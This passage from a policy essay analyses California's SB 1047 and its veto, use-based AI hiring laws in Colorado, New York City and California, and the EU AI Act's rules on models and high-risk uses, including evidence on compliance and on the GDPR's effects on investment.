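Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, judged the amended bill about halfway between its own version and the original. In a letter to Newsom, it wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). It still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to measure compliance with a standard as open-ended as reasonable care.

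### Liability for other people's misuse

The first objection from innovation concerned liability. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would punish the original developer of a model as well as the person who misused it, although no developer can predict every use. She argued that developers would become defensive and build less. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", as quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

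The claim about jail was wrong even before the amendments. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the criminal penalty applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government, and Wiener later removed it.

Li's claim was partly right. The bill applied to harm done by someone else if a covered model had materially enabled it. Anthropic saw this as an advantage, because a developer that shares responsibility for foreseeable misuse has a reason to write a safety protocol that works. But a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken the law merely because a criminal used its model. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It required developers to test only for a short list of catastrophic uses, not to predict every use.

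The meaning of reasonable care was a more serious difficulty. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in a letter that standard tests for critical harm did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The final text would have required courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols. These factors give little guidance to a company deciding whether to release a model. However, developers could already be sued for carelessness under ordinary injury law, which gives even less guidance about what a careful AI company does. The uncertainty therefore predated the bill, which would have allowed the attorney general to sue as well and added some heavy penalties.

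### The risk of publishing an open-weight model

Li also argued that the bill would hinder open-source development, because it required a "kill switch" that a developer cannot build into copies on other people's computers. Lofgren added that no entrepreneur would base a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time.

The bill's final text doesn't support either point. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". As Marcus replied to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*, a copy that someone else had downloaded and was running was outside the developer's control. A start-up that uses a model through the developer's servers can lose access, but that can happen without any law.

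The decision to publish a model raised a different issue, because the safety protocol had to assess what could happen after other people modified it, for instance by removing its safeguards. A developer cannot recall published parameters, so it has to judge the risks of modified versions correctly before release, without seeing them. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, described this as "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". His description ignores the standard of care, but he identified the right problem. If a model could materially help someone build a weapon, and no known safeguard survived retraining, its developer could hardly have published it lawfully.

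A coalition letter hosted by the R Street Institute, written about an earlier version of the bill, accepted that it would ban no existing open model but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. That was a fair prediction if models became dangerous enough, and supporters would call it the purpose of the bill. Lofgren cited a federal report of July 2024, which found that the government should monitor open models but not yet restrict them. SB 1047 would also have let developers test and release open models, and would have stopped a release only where the risk was unreasonable.

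After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the better argument that if California restricted the publication of a dangerous model, somebody could publish an equivalent in another state and Californians could download it. The bill also applied to developers based elsewhere, but California would have struggled to enforce it against one with no business in the state. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, also a Democratic representative from California, preferred federal control of the physical tools needed to make weapons. Such controls could impede a biological attack even if the attacker had a capable model, but they would do little against a cyberattack, which requires only a computer.

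### A start-up that spends $1 million

Suppose a company uses more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of $200 million, to train a model and then publishes its weights. A start-up downloads the model and spends $1 million fine-tuning it to review contracts. At $1.44 an hour for an A100 chip, the lowest rental price quoted in the licensing debate, $1 million buys about 7.8 × 10^23 operations at full rated speed. That is about a fortieth of the compute threshold for fine-tuning, and $1 million is a tenth of the cost threshold.

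SB 1047 would therefore have imposed no duties on the start-up, which would not have needed a protocol, an audit, a shutdown capability or a report. Its cloud provider would not have had to check the start-up's identity either, because that duty would have applied only to customers using enough computation to train a covered model.

The original developer would have had all the duties described above. Before publishing the model, it would have had to consider whether people who retrained it could use it to cause a critical harm. It would not have had to switch off the start-up's copy or track what the start-up did with it. SB 1047 would have been irrelevant if the contract software gave bad advice, because the customer could sue under ordinary law.

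If a criminal had obtained the start-up's version and used it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage, the attorney general could have sued the original developer. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer had violated the act, for example by failing to take reasonable care, and that the violation had caused the damage. The penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million, and the court could also have awarded damages.

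The bill's text had an odd gap, because a fine-tuned copy that did not qualify as a new covered model counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. The table applies the fine-tuning clauses literally, at the same chip price.

| Spent on fine-tuning | Operations bought | Status of the new version | Duties of the company that fine-tuned it |
|---|---|---|---|
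| $1 million | 7.8 × 10^23 | Neither covered model nor derivative | None |
| $12 million | 9.4 × 10^24 | Derivative | None |
| $40 million | 3.1 × 10^25 | Covered model | All the duties of a developer |

This was probably a drafting mistake, since cheap retraining is an obvious way to remove a safeguard. In the example, the attorney general could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the attack, but the developer would have had a defence that the bill's supporters almost certainly did not intend.

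The bill's main risk to start-ups was indirect. Lofgren wrote that small companies can use advanced models because bigger ones have published them, and that a company afraid of liability might stop publishing. She pointed out that Meta had just withheld a new model from Europe because of the rules there. This shows that a developer may respond to regulation by holding a model back, but it was one decision by one company under different laws. This could have harmed a start-up under SB 1047, but only if a developer held back a model that it could have shown to be reasonably safe and no other suitable model was available. The claim that compliance itself would crush start-ups is much weaker. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, said that start-ups would find it much harder than Google to set up compliance systems. But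 only a start-up able to spend over $100 million on one training run, or over $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model, would have needed them.

### Votes, supporters and opponents

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Opposition grew over the summer. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Press releases at the time gave slightly different totals.

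Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill. Bengio (2024) called it "a positive and reasonable step", and Hinton, quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, wanted "legislation with real teeth". Two other prominent researchers, Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun, opposed the bill, as did Li. Fortune (2024) named Ng and LeCun among the bill's critics in July. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren and Eshoo, wrote to Newsom opposing it, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

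The large developers mostly disliked the bill, which makes it a poor example of incumbents asking for regulation. Google and Meta expressed concerns, and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI (2024) warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of national security. It accepted that states could make targeted laws on problems such as bias in hiring. A federal law with identical duties would therefore have met part of OpenAI's objection.

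### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California cannot wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a state law may be justified if Congress does not act. He objected to the bill's choice of models. By covering only the largest and most expensive, he argued, the bill might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, while imposing strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

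Newsom was right that SB 1047 would have missed some dangerous small, specialised models. The drug-discovery program that researchers had used to find poisons cost far less than $100 million, and the Government Operations Agency could not have extended the bill to such programs, because it had no power over the cost threshold. That is a reason to add a rule for dangerous small models, but it doesn't justify leaving large ones unregulated. The danger of false security also looks modest, given that Newsom had, by his own account, signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

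His alternative test, the place of deployment, works well for a tool with a known purpose. It separates a hospital's diagnostic software, which is high-risk, from a program that recommends films. But a general model has no single place of deployment. Someone who asks a chatbot at home for help with a pathogen is not in a high-risk environment, is not making a critical decision and may use no sensitive data. The danger comes from a capability that the developer could have tested for before release. The test also doesn't help with a model that is stolen before it is deployed.

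The remark about basic functions is partly fair as a criticism of the fixed costs to developers, who would have needed a protocol and an annual audit even if a huge model turned out to be harmless. It does not apply to ordinary users, since a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill.

### Training costs and open-weight models since the veto

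The R Street coalition also pointed out that, because computation gets cheaper, a competitor could train an equally capable model six months later and escape regulation altogether. The estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier strengthen this point. Even if chip prices stayed the same, a capability that first required $300 million of computation would cost $100 million a year later at the 3-fold rate, or $50 million at the 6-fold rate. Most later developers would therefore have avoided the testing for danger required of the first.

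This complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that SB 1047 would stifle small developers. The dollar thresholds would have exempted a growing number of them, though the bill would then have covered less of the risk.

The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the bill reached his desk gives an idea of how quickly this could have happened. In the report, which preceded California's narrower 2025 law, SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues name eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, only one of these, xAI's Grok-3, had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. At least three were open-weight: DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The list suggests that the gap between open and closed models was small in early 2025, although it is a set of examples and does not measure that gap.

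Within six months of the veto, developers were publishing models that experts placed at the frontier, apparently without reaching the bill's compute threshold. SB 1047 would not have stopped those releases, so the fear that it would quickly end open-weight development looks exaggerated. This is also a problem for the bill's supporters, because SB 1047 would not have required the developers to find out whether those models could enable a critical harm before publishing them.

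## Hiring laws in Colorado, New York City and California: regulating use instead

Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it applied regardless of where and how people would use a model. Other opponents of development rules go further and want governments to regulate only the use of AI. New York City passed such a law for hiring in 2021, and Colorado and California have since passed their own. Experience with these laws gives some evidence of what use rules achieve and what burdens they impose.

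### The argument for regulating use

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that governments have long regulated how people use a technology rather than how engineers make it. No single law governs how to build a computer, but a person who commits a crime with one is guilty. If somebody attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the state punishes the attacker rather than regulating how hammers are made. American legislators likewise put no duties on the developers of the protocols that carry internet traffic, web pages and email, but anyone who broke the law using them was liable.

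Perault also doubts that development rules help victims. A duty that depends on how much computing was used to train a model does not affect whether prosecutors can convict somebody who uses it for fraud. The laws on fraud, civil rights, competition and deceptive trade practices have no exception for AI, so he would rather spend public money on enforcing them, for example by training prosecutors to handle AI cases. He accepts new laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including harm to competition.

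The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), compares a model to a web browser or a word processor, whose makers also cannot prevent every harmful use. He argues that if the law made developers of such general tools liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build them. He would instead regulate applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

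These areas need different rules because the harms differ. The same model might expose a patient's records in a clinic and reject a qualified applicant in a personnel office. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Congress passed it before algorithms were common in medicine, but it still limits what AI tools may do with patient data because it protects the data whatever technology is used.

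Perault's history is selective, because governments also control the making of some things, including medicines and experimental aircraft, where a mistake can kill people before anyone can sue. A hammer can injure only a few people, and the police can usually find out who was holding it. The precedents therefore don't settle whether a frontier model should be treated like a hammer or like a new drug. Perault's argument is strongest for harms that have an identifiable culprit and that a court can put right, so discrimination in hiring is a favourable test of it.

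Perault mainly wants the state to punish harmful acts after they happen. The employment laws go further, because they impose duties on everyone who uses AI for a certain purpose, including employers who have never discriminated. In that respect they resemble rules on AI development.

### Colorado's act of 2024 and its replacement

Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on AI, in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems, those used in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Developers of these systems and deployers, the organisations that use them, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act also required annual impact assessments, written reviews of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*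 (2026).

When Polis signed the act, he criticised its "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The legislature postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, 2026). Then xAI, the developer of Grok, asked a federal court to block the act. The state's attorney general joined xAI in requesting a pause in enforcement. The court ordered one on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

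Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect, and nobody can measure whether it would have reduced discrimination. The new act is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but xAI signalled in May that it would ask the court to block this act too.

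The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that "materially influence" a decision about a person's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the deployer turns somebody down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then correct false personal data, but not the score the tool produced from that data, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the tool, and must not simply defer to it.

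The developer of such a tool must give deployers documentation on its intended uses, known limitations and training data. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before taking enforcement action.

The new act dropped the duty of care against discrimination and the annual assessments. Discrimination in hiring remains illegal under older laws, and if a rejected applicant sues under Colorado's older laws, the new act divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. Colorado thus moved towards Perault's position, with the older laws punishing discrimination and the new act giving applicants some of the information they need to prove it.

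Suppose a shop in Denver with twenty employees ranks job applicants with a tool that a start-up built on a frontier model. Because the ranking affects who gets an interview, the shop would have to post a notice, send explanations to the people it rejects and keep records for three years. The act's definition of a deployer sets no minimum size. The start-up would have to write the documentation and keep it up to date.

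The company that trained the frontier model would probably have no duties. The act exempts the maker of a component if somebody else builds it into a hiring tool without the maker's knowledge. It also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions about people and its terms of use forbid using it for them. This makes sense in a law against discrimination, because the shop and the start-up decide how to rank applicants. But it leaves the compliance work to the shop and the start-up, and Perault opposes development rules partly because start-ups lack the lawyers to comply with them.

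### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for researchers to study its results. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

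The audit centres on the impact ratio. For each group, the auditor divides the share of applicants that the tool selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30 ÷ 30 = 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 |

Federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination. To reach 0.8, the tool in the example would have to select 48 women instead of 40. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool, but anyone who wanted to sue the employer under federal law could use the published ratio as evidence.

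Many tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity, but if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

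### How many employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and asked employers to correct any errors. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

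These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its procedures. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law or is exempt. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

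The study had other limits. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Most of the employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates, which leaves out much of the labour market. The researchers also included employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably made the compliance rate look higher than it was.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, a surprisingly good result. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law gives employers a reason to withhold audits, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 may therefore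 be safer withholding the audit and risking the fine.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) continued the search until November 2024. After hundreds of hours they found 116 audits in 44 reports, including audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The law would not cover some of that software, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke it. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and that the missing data could often have hidden ratios below 0.8.

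Enforcement was also weak. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Over two years the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The DCWP has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

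The department depends on complaints, but applicants often do not know that software has screened them, as the comptroller's office explained in a newsletter reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The employers that disclose least are therefore the least likely to be investigated. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

The law also places its duties on employers, who know the least about the software. Most lease their tools from vendors, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the training data. New York City could regulate employers within its borders, but not software companies based elsewhere. Colorado's new act addresses this by requiring developers to give deployers documentation.

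The city could correct much of this by redrafting the law to define a covered tool by what it does, create a public register of audits and let inspectors demand documents without waiting for a complaint. The number of employers would still be a problem. A regulator of frontier developers can know every company it oversees, but the DCWP checked 32 employers in two years and missed most of the apparent violations among them.

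### California's law on firing by software

California's legislature tried to regulate a wider range of employment decisions in 2025 with SB 7. The bill would have required employers to give workers at least 30 days' notice before starting to use an automated system for decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. It would also have protected independent contractors, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned that this would make contractors more expensive for small businesses.

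Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, complaining that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as quoted by Elletson (2025) in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. A year earlier he had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, a bill to regulate development rather than use. Either kind of rule evidently risks covering too much harmless activity.

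On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, excludes contractors, and does not require advance notice. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). If an employer relies on the system "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and, if asked, describe the data about the employee.

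The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on legally protected leave, the employer cannot use the result to discipline or dismiss them. The software may have read the timecards correctly. Regulating use works better here than regulating development would, because the explanation for the absences was in the employer's own records and no test of an AI model before release would have revealed the mistake.

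SB 947 does not define "primarily", which leaves a gap like the one in New York. An employer could say that the manager's judgement mattered most and that the software only supported it. Enforcement may still be easier than in New York, because employees know when they have lost their jobs and have a strong reason to challenge the decision. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can all enforce the law.

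Another law Newsom signed, AB 1883, shows how specific a use rule can be. From January 2027, it will prohibit employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states, except for safety, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Developers could still sell emotion-recognition models for other uses. A rule on development could hardly distinguish between these uses, since the developer may not know who will buy the model.

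### What use rules can reach

Use rules suit hiring discrimination because there is an employer to hold responsible, an outcome that officials can measure and a victim whom a court can compensate. General laws can address some of this discrimination without a statute on AI. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case on algorithmic bias in hiring, over software that automatically rejected older applicants. That supports Perault's view that existing laws apply to AI. But the software rejected everyone above a certain age, which is unusually easy to prove. If a tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, no single rejection reveals the disparity, and the commission would normally learn of it only if somebody complained. Duties to audit and disclose are meant to reveal such patterns, but New York's experience suggests that they fail when employers can decide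 whether the duties apply to them.

These laws do little to prevent the harms SB 1047 addressed, because they bind employers and not anonymous attackers or developers that have yet to release their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on models and rules on uses may both miss the most worrying risks of frontier development, and it prefers to regulate large developers as companies.

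Perault could reply that criminal law already covers attacks made with AI. Whether that is enough depends on how likely an irreparable catastrophe is, which a decade of evidence about hiring software would not show.

### How many organisations each kind of rule binds

Use rules apply to far more organisations than rules on developing frontier AI, though they are often presented as the lighter option. SB 1047 would have covered very few developers at first, whereas California's new law on dismissals could apply to almost any employer that scores its staff's productivity or attendance by computer. ITPro cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for managing workers by algorithm. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* endorses the view that regulating by use or risk may sound friendlier to markets but "often results in a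 far broader regulatory scope".

The cost of a law to a single business is a poor guide to its total burden, because small costs can add up across many businesses. Suppose a development rule costs each developer $2 million a year, as assumed earlier, and covers ten developers, for a total of $20 million. A use rule that costs each employer only $5,000 a year reaches the same total at 4,000 employers. These figures are invented, and the real costs could favour either approach.

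Total compliance cost also leaves out the benefits lost when a rule delays or blocks a model. If a development rule delays a model by six months, it delays everything people might have done with the model, including medical research. A hiring rule leaves the model available for those other uses, which is the strongest economic reason to prefer use rules. This reason applies most to a licence, which lets an official block release, and less to a duty to test and report, which might cause little delay.

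Rules on use can discourage valuable activity too. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City while continuing to use them elsewhere. The law did some good if those tools were biased, but it left applicants in New York worse off if the tools were fairer than the recruiters who replaced them. No law makes employers publish the biases of their human recruiters, so nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

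## The EU AI Act: rules on models and on uses in one statute

The European Union's AI Act regulates both the use of AI and the development of general-purpose models, so it allows a comparison of the two kinds of rule under one legislature. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Britain, by contrast, has so far left existing regulators to deal with AI where people use it, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes. Europe's older law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provides some of the best evidence on whether regulating technology slows innovation and favours incumbents.

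### Duties on high-risk uses

The rules on uses sort AI systems by risk. They ban a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most of the duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* divides into two groups. One is AI used as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The other is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Chatbots and deepfakes require only disclosure, and most other AI has few duties or none.

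In the earlier example, the tool that ranked job applicants for a hospital would be high-risk because of its purpose, whatever model it ran on. The software firm would have to manage the tool's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and assess whether the tool met the act's requirements before selling it. The hospital would have to follow the firm's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the tool.

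These requirements are general, so the act relies on European standards bodies to turn them into technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without a standard, the software firm must work out for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or sufficient human oversight.

### Duties on general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what its abilities and limits are, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The act presumes systemic risk at a threshold 100 times higher, 10^25 FLOP, where it adds the testing, security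 and reporting duties described earlier. The systemic risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The start-up in the SB 1047 example, which spent $1 million fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations, would have used less than 1% of the original computation.

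Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open-source model that meets certain conditions may be exempt from some of the act's documentation duties. Its developer still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, so the developer of a powerful open-weight model has to test it and deal with its risks before publishing it, as under SB 1047.

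### The code of practice and the Commission's powers

Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show providers how they could meet the model duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts 12 commitments, 10 of them in the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which the introduction estimates to be 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

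Signing the code is voluntary. If a company signs, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether the company follows the code, which should mean less paperwork. Companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

About 26 companies signed the code at first, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused because it thought the code would hold back innovation, and it accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path" (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026 included Anthropic but neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The act binds all these companies, whether or not they signed the code, if they offer general-purpose models in the EU.

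Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's duties on model providers. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
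|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is harsh on small developers. The act has the same two figures for most breaches of the high-risk duties, but there small companies face whichever is lower. A company with €50 million in turnover would therefore risk a fine of up to €15 million under the model rules, compared with €1.5 million under the high-risk rules. The Commission has to set proportionate fines, but the maximums still don't reflect the usual argument that model rules spare small companies.

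### Why the EU postponed only the use duties

The duties on models began on schedule on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties on high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for safety components in products. A few days before the first of these dates, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

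National Law Review says that the delay only gives companies more time and leaves the underlying duties unchanged, but the delay also increases the number of high-risk systems that may never have to comply. The act covers a high-risk system already on the market at the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. For example, a software firm that first sells a hiring tool to private companies in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged tool after the duties take effect in December without meeting them. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale.

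The postponement seems to support the view that use rules are the heavier burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, had already cited the AI Act as a sign that rules on use can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often much more so. They added that use rules also burden developers indirectly, because the cost of compliance deters customers from adopting AI.

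The Omnibus says that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", but attributes this to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and certification. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, still opposed a delay but insisted that standards and authorities be ready. The Commission proposed a delay two months later. A Council of the EU document on the proposal lists guidance still in preparation, including guidance on how to classify a system as high-risk. Without that guidance, companies would have struggled to tell whether the rules covered them, and so to plan their compliance.

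The missing standards are partly connected to the burden, though. Rules for hiring tools, credit scores and medical devices need many standards, and all 27 member states have to appoint authorities. The model duties needed one code and one main regulator. The postponement is good evidence that an economy-wide use rule is slower to prepare partly because it covers so much. It does not show that the burden of the high-risk duties would have outweighed their benefits, since companies have never had to comply with them.

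The Omnibus also relaxed a rule on use after complaints about the burden on smaller businesses. The act originally required every company that provides or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood it sufficiently, and now requires only measures to support that understanding. But the same law banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A narrow ban can start quickly because companies do not need a long technical standard to know what it forbids.

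The Act phased in its duties on model providers. The Commission could not fine them for the first year, and providers of models already on the market in August 2025 had longer to comply.

### What happened after the GDPR

Nobody can yet measure how the AI Act affects investment, because half of it has not taken effect and the Commission has only recently begun to enforce the rest. An older comparison is the GDPR, which has restricted how organisations collect and use personal data since May 2018. Economists have studied what happened to start-ups, apps and the companies that supply technology to websites under it.

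Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. They estimated that the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%. Comparing the two regions removes the effect of anything that changed both equally, such as a worldwide fall in technology shares.

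The estimate may overstate Europe's loss because it compares Europe with America, and investors may have moved deals from one to the other. If each region starts with 100 deals and ten move from Europe to America, Europe has 90 and America 110, a gap of 20, although Europe has lost only ten. The estimate also covers only about four months after the law took effect, when some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would apply it.

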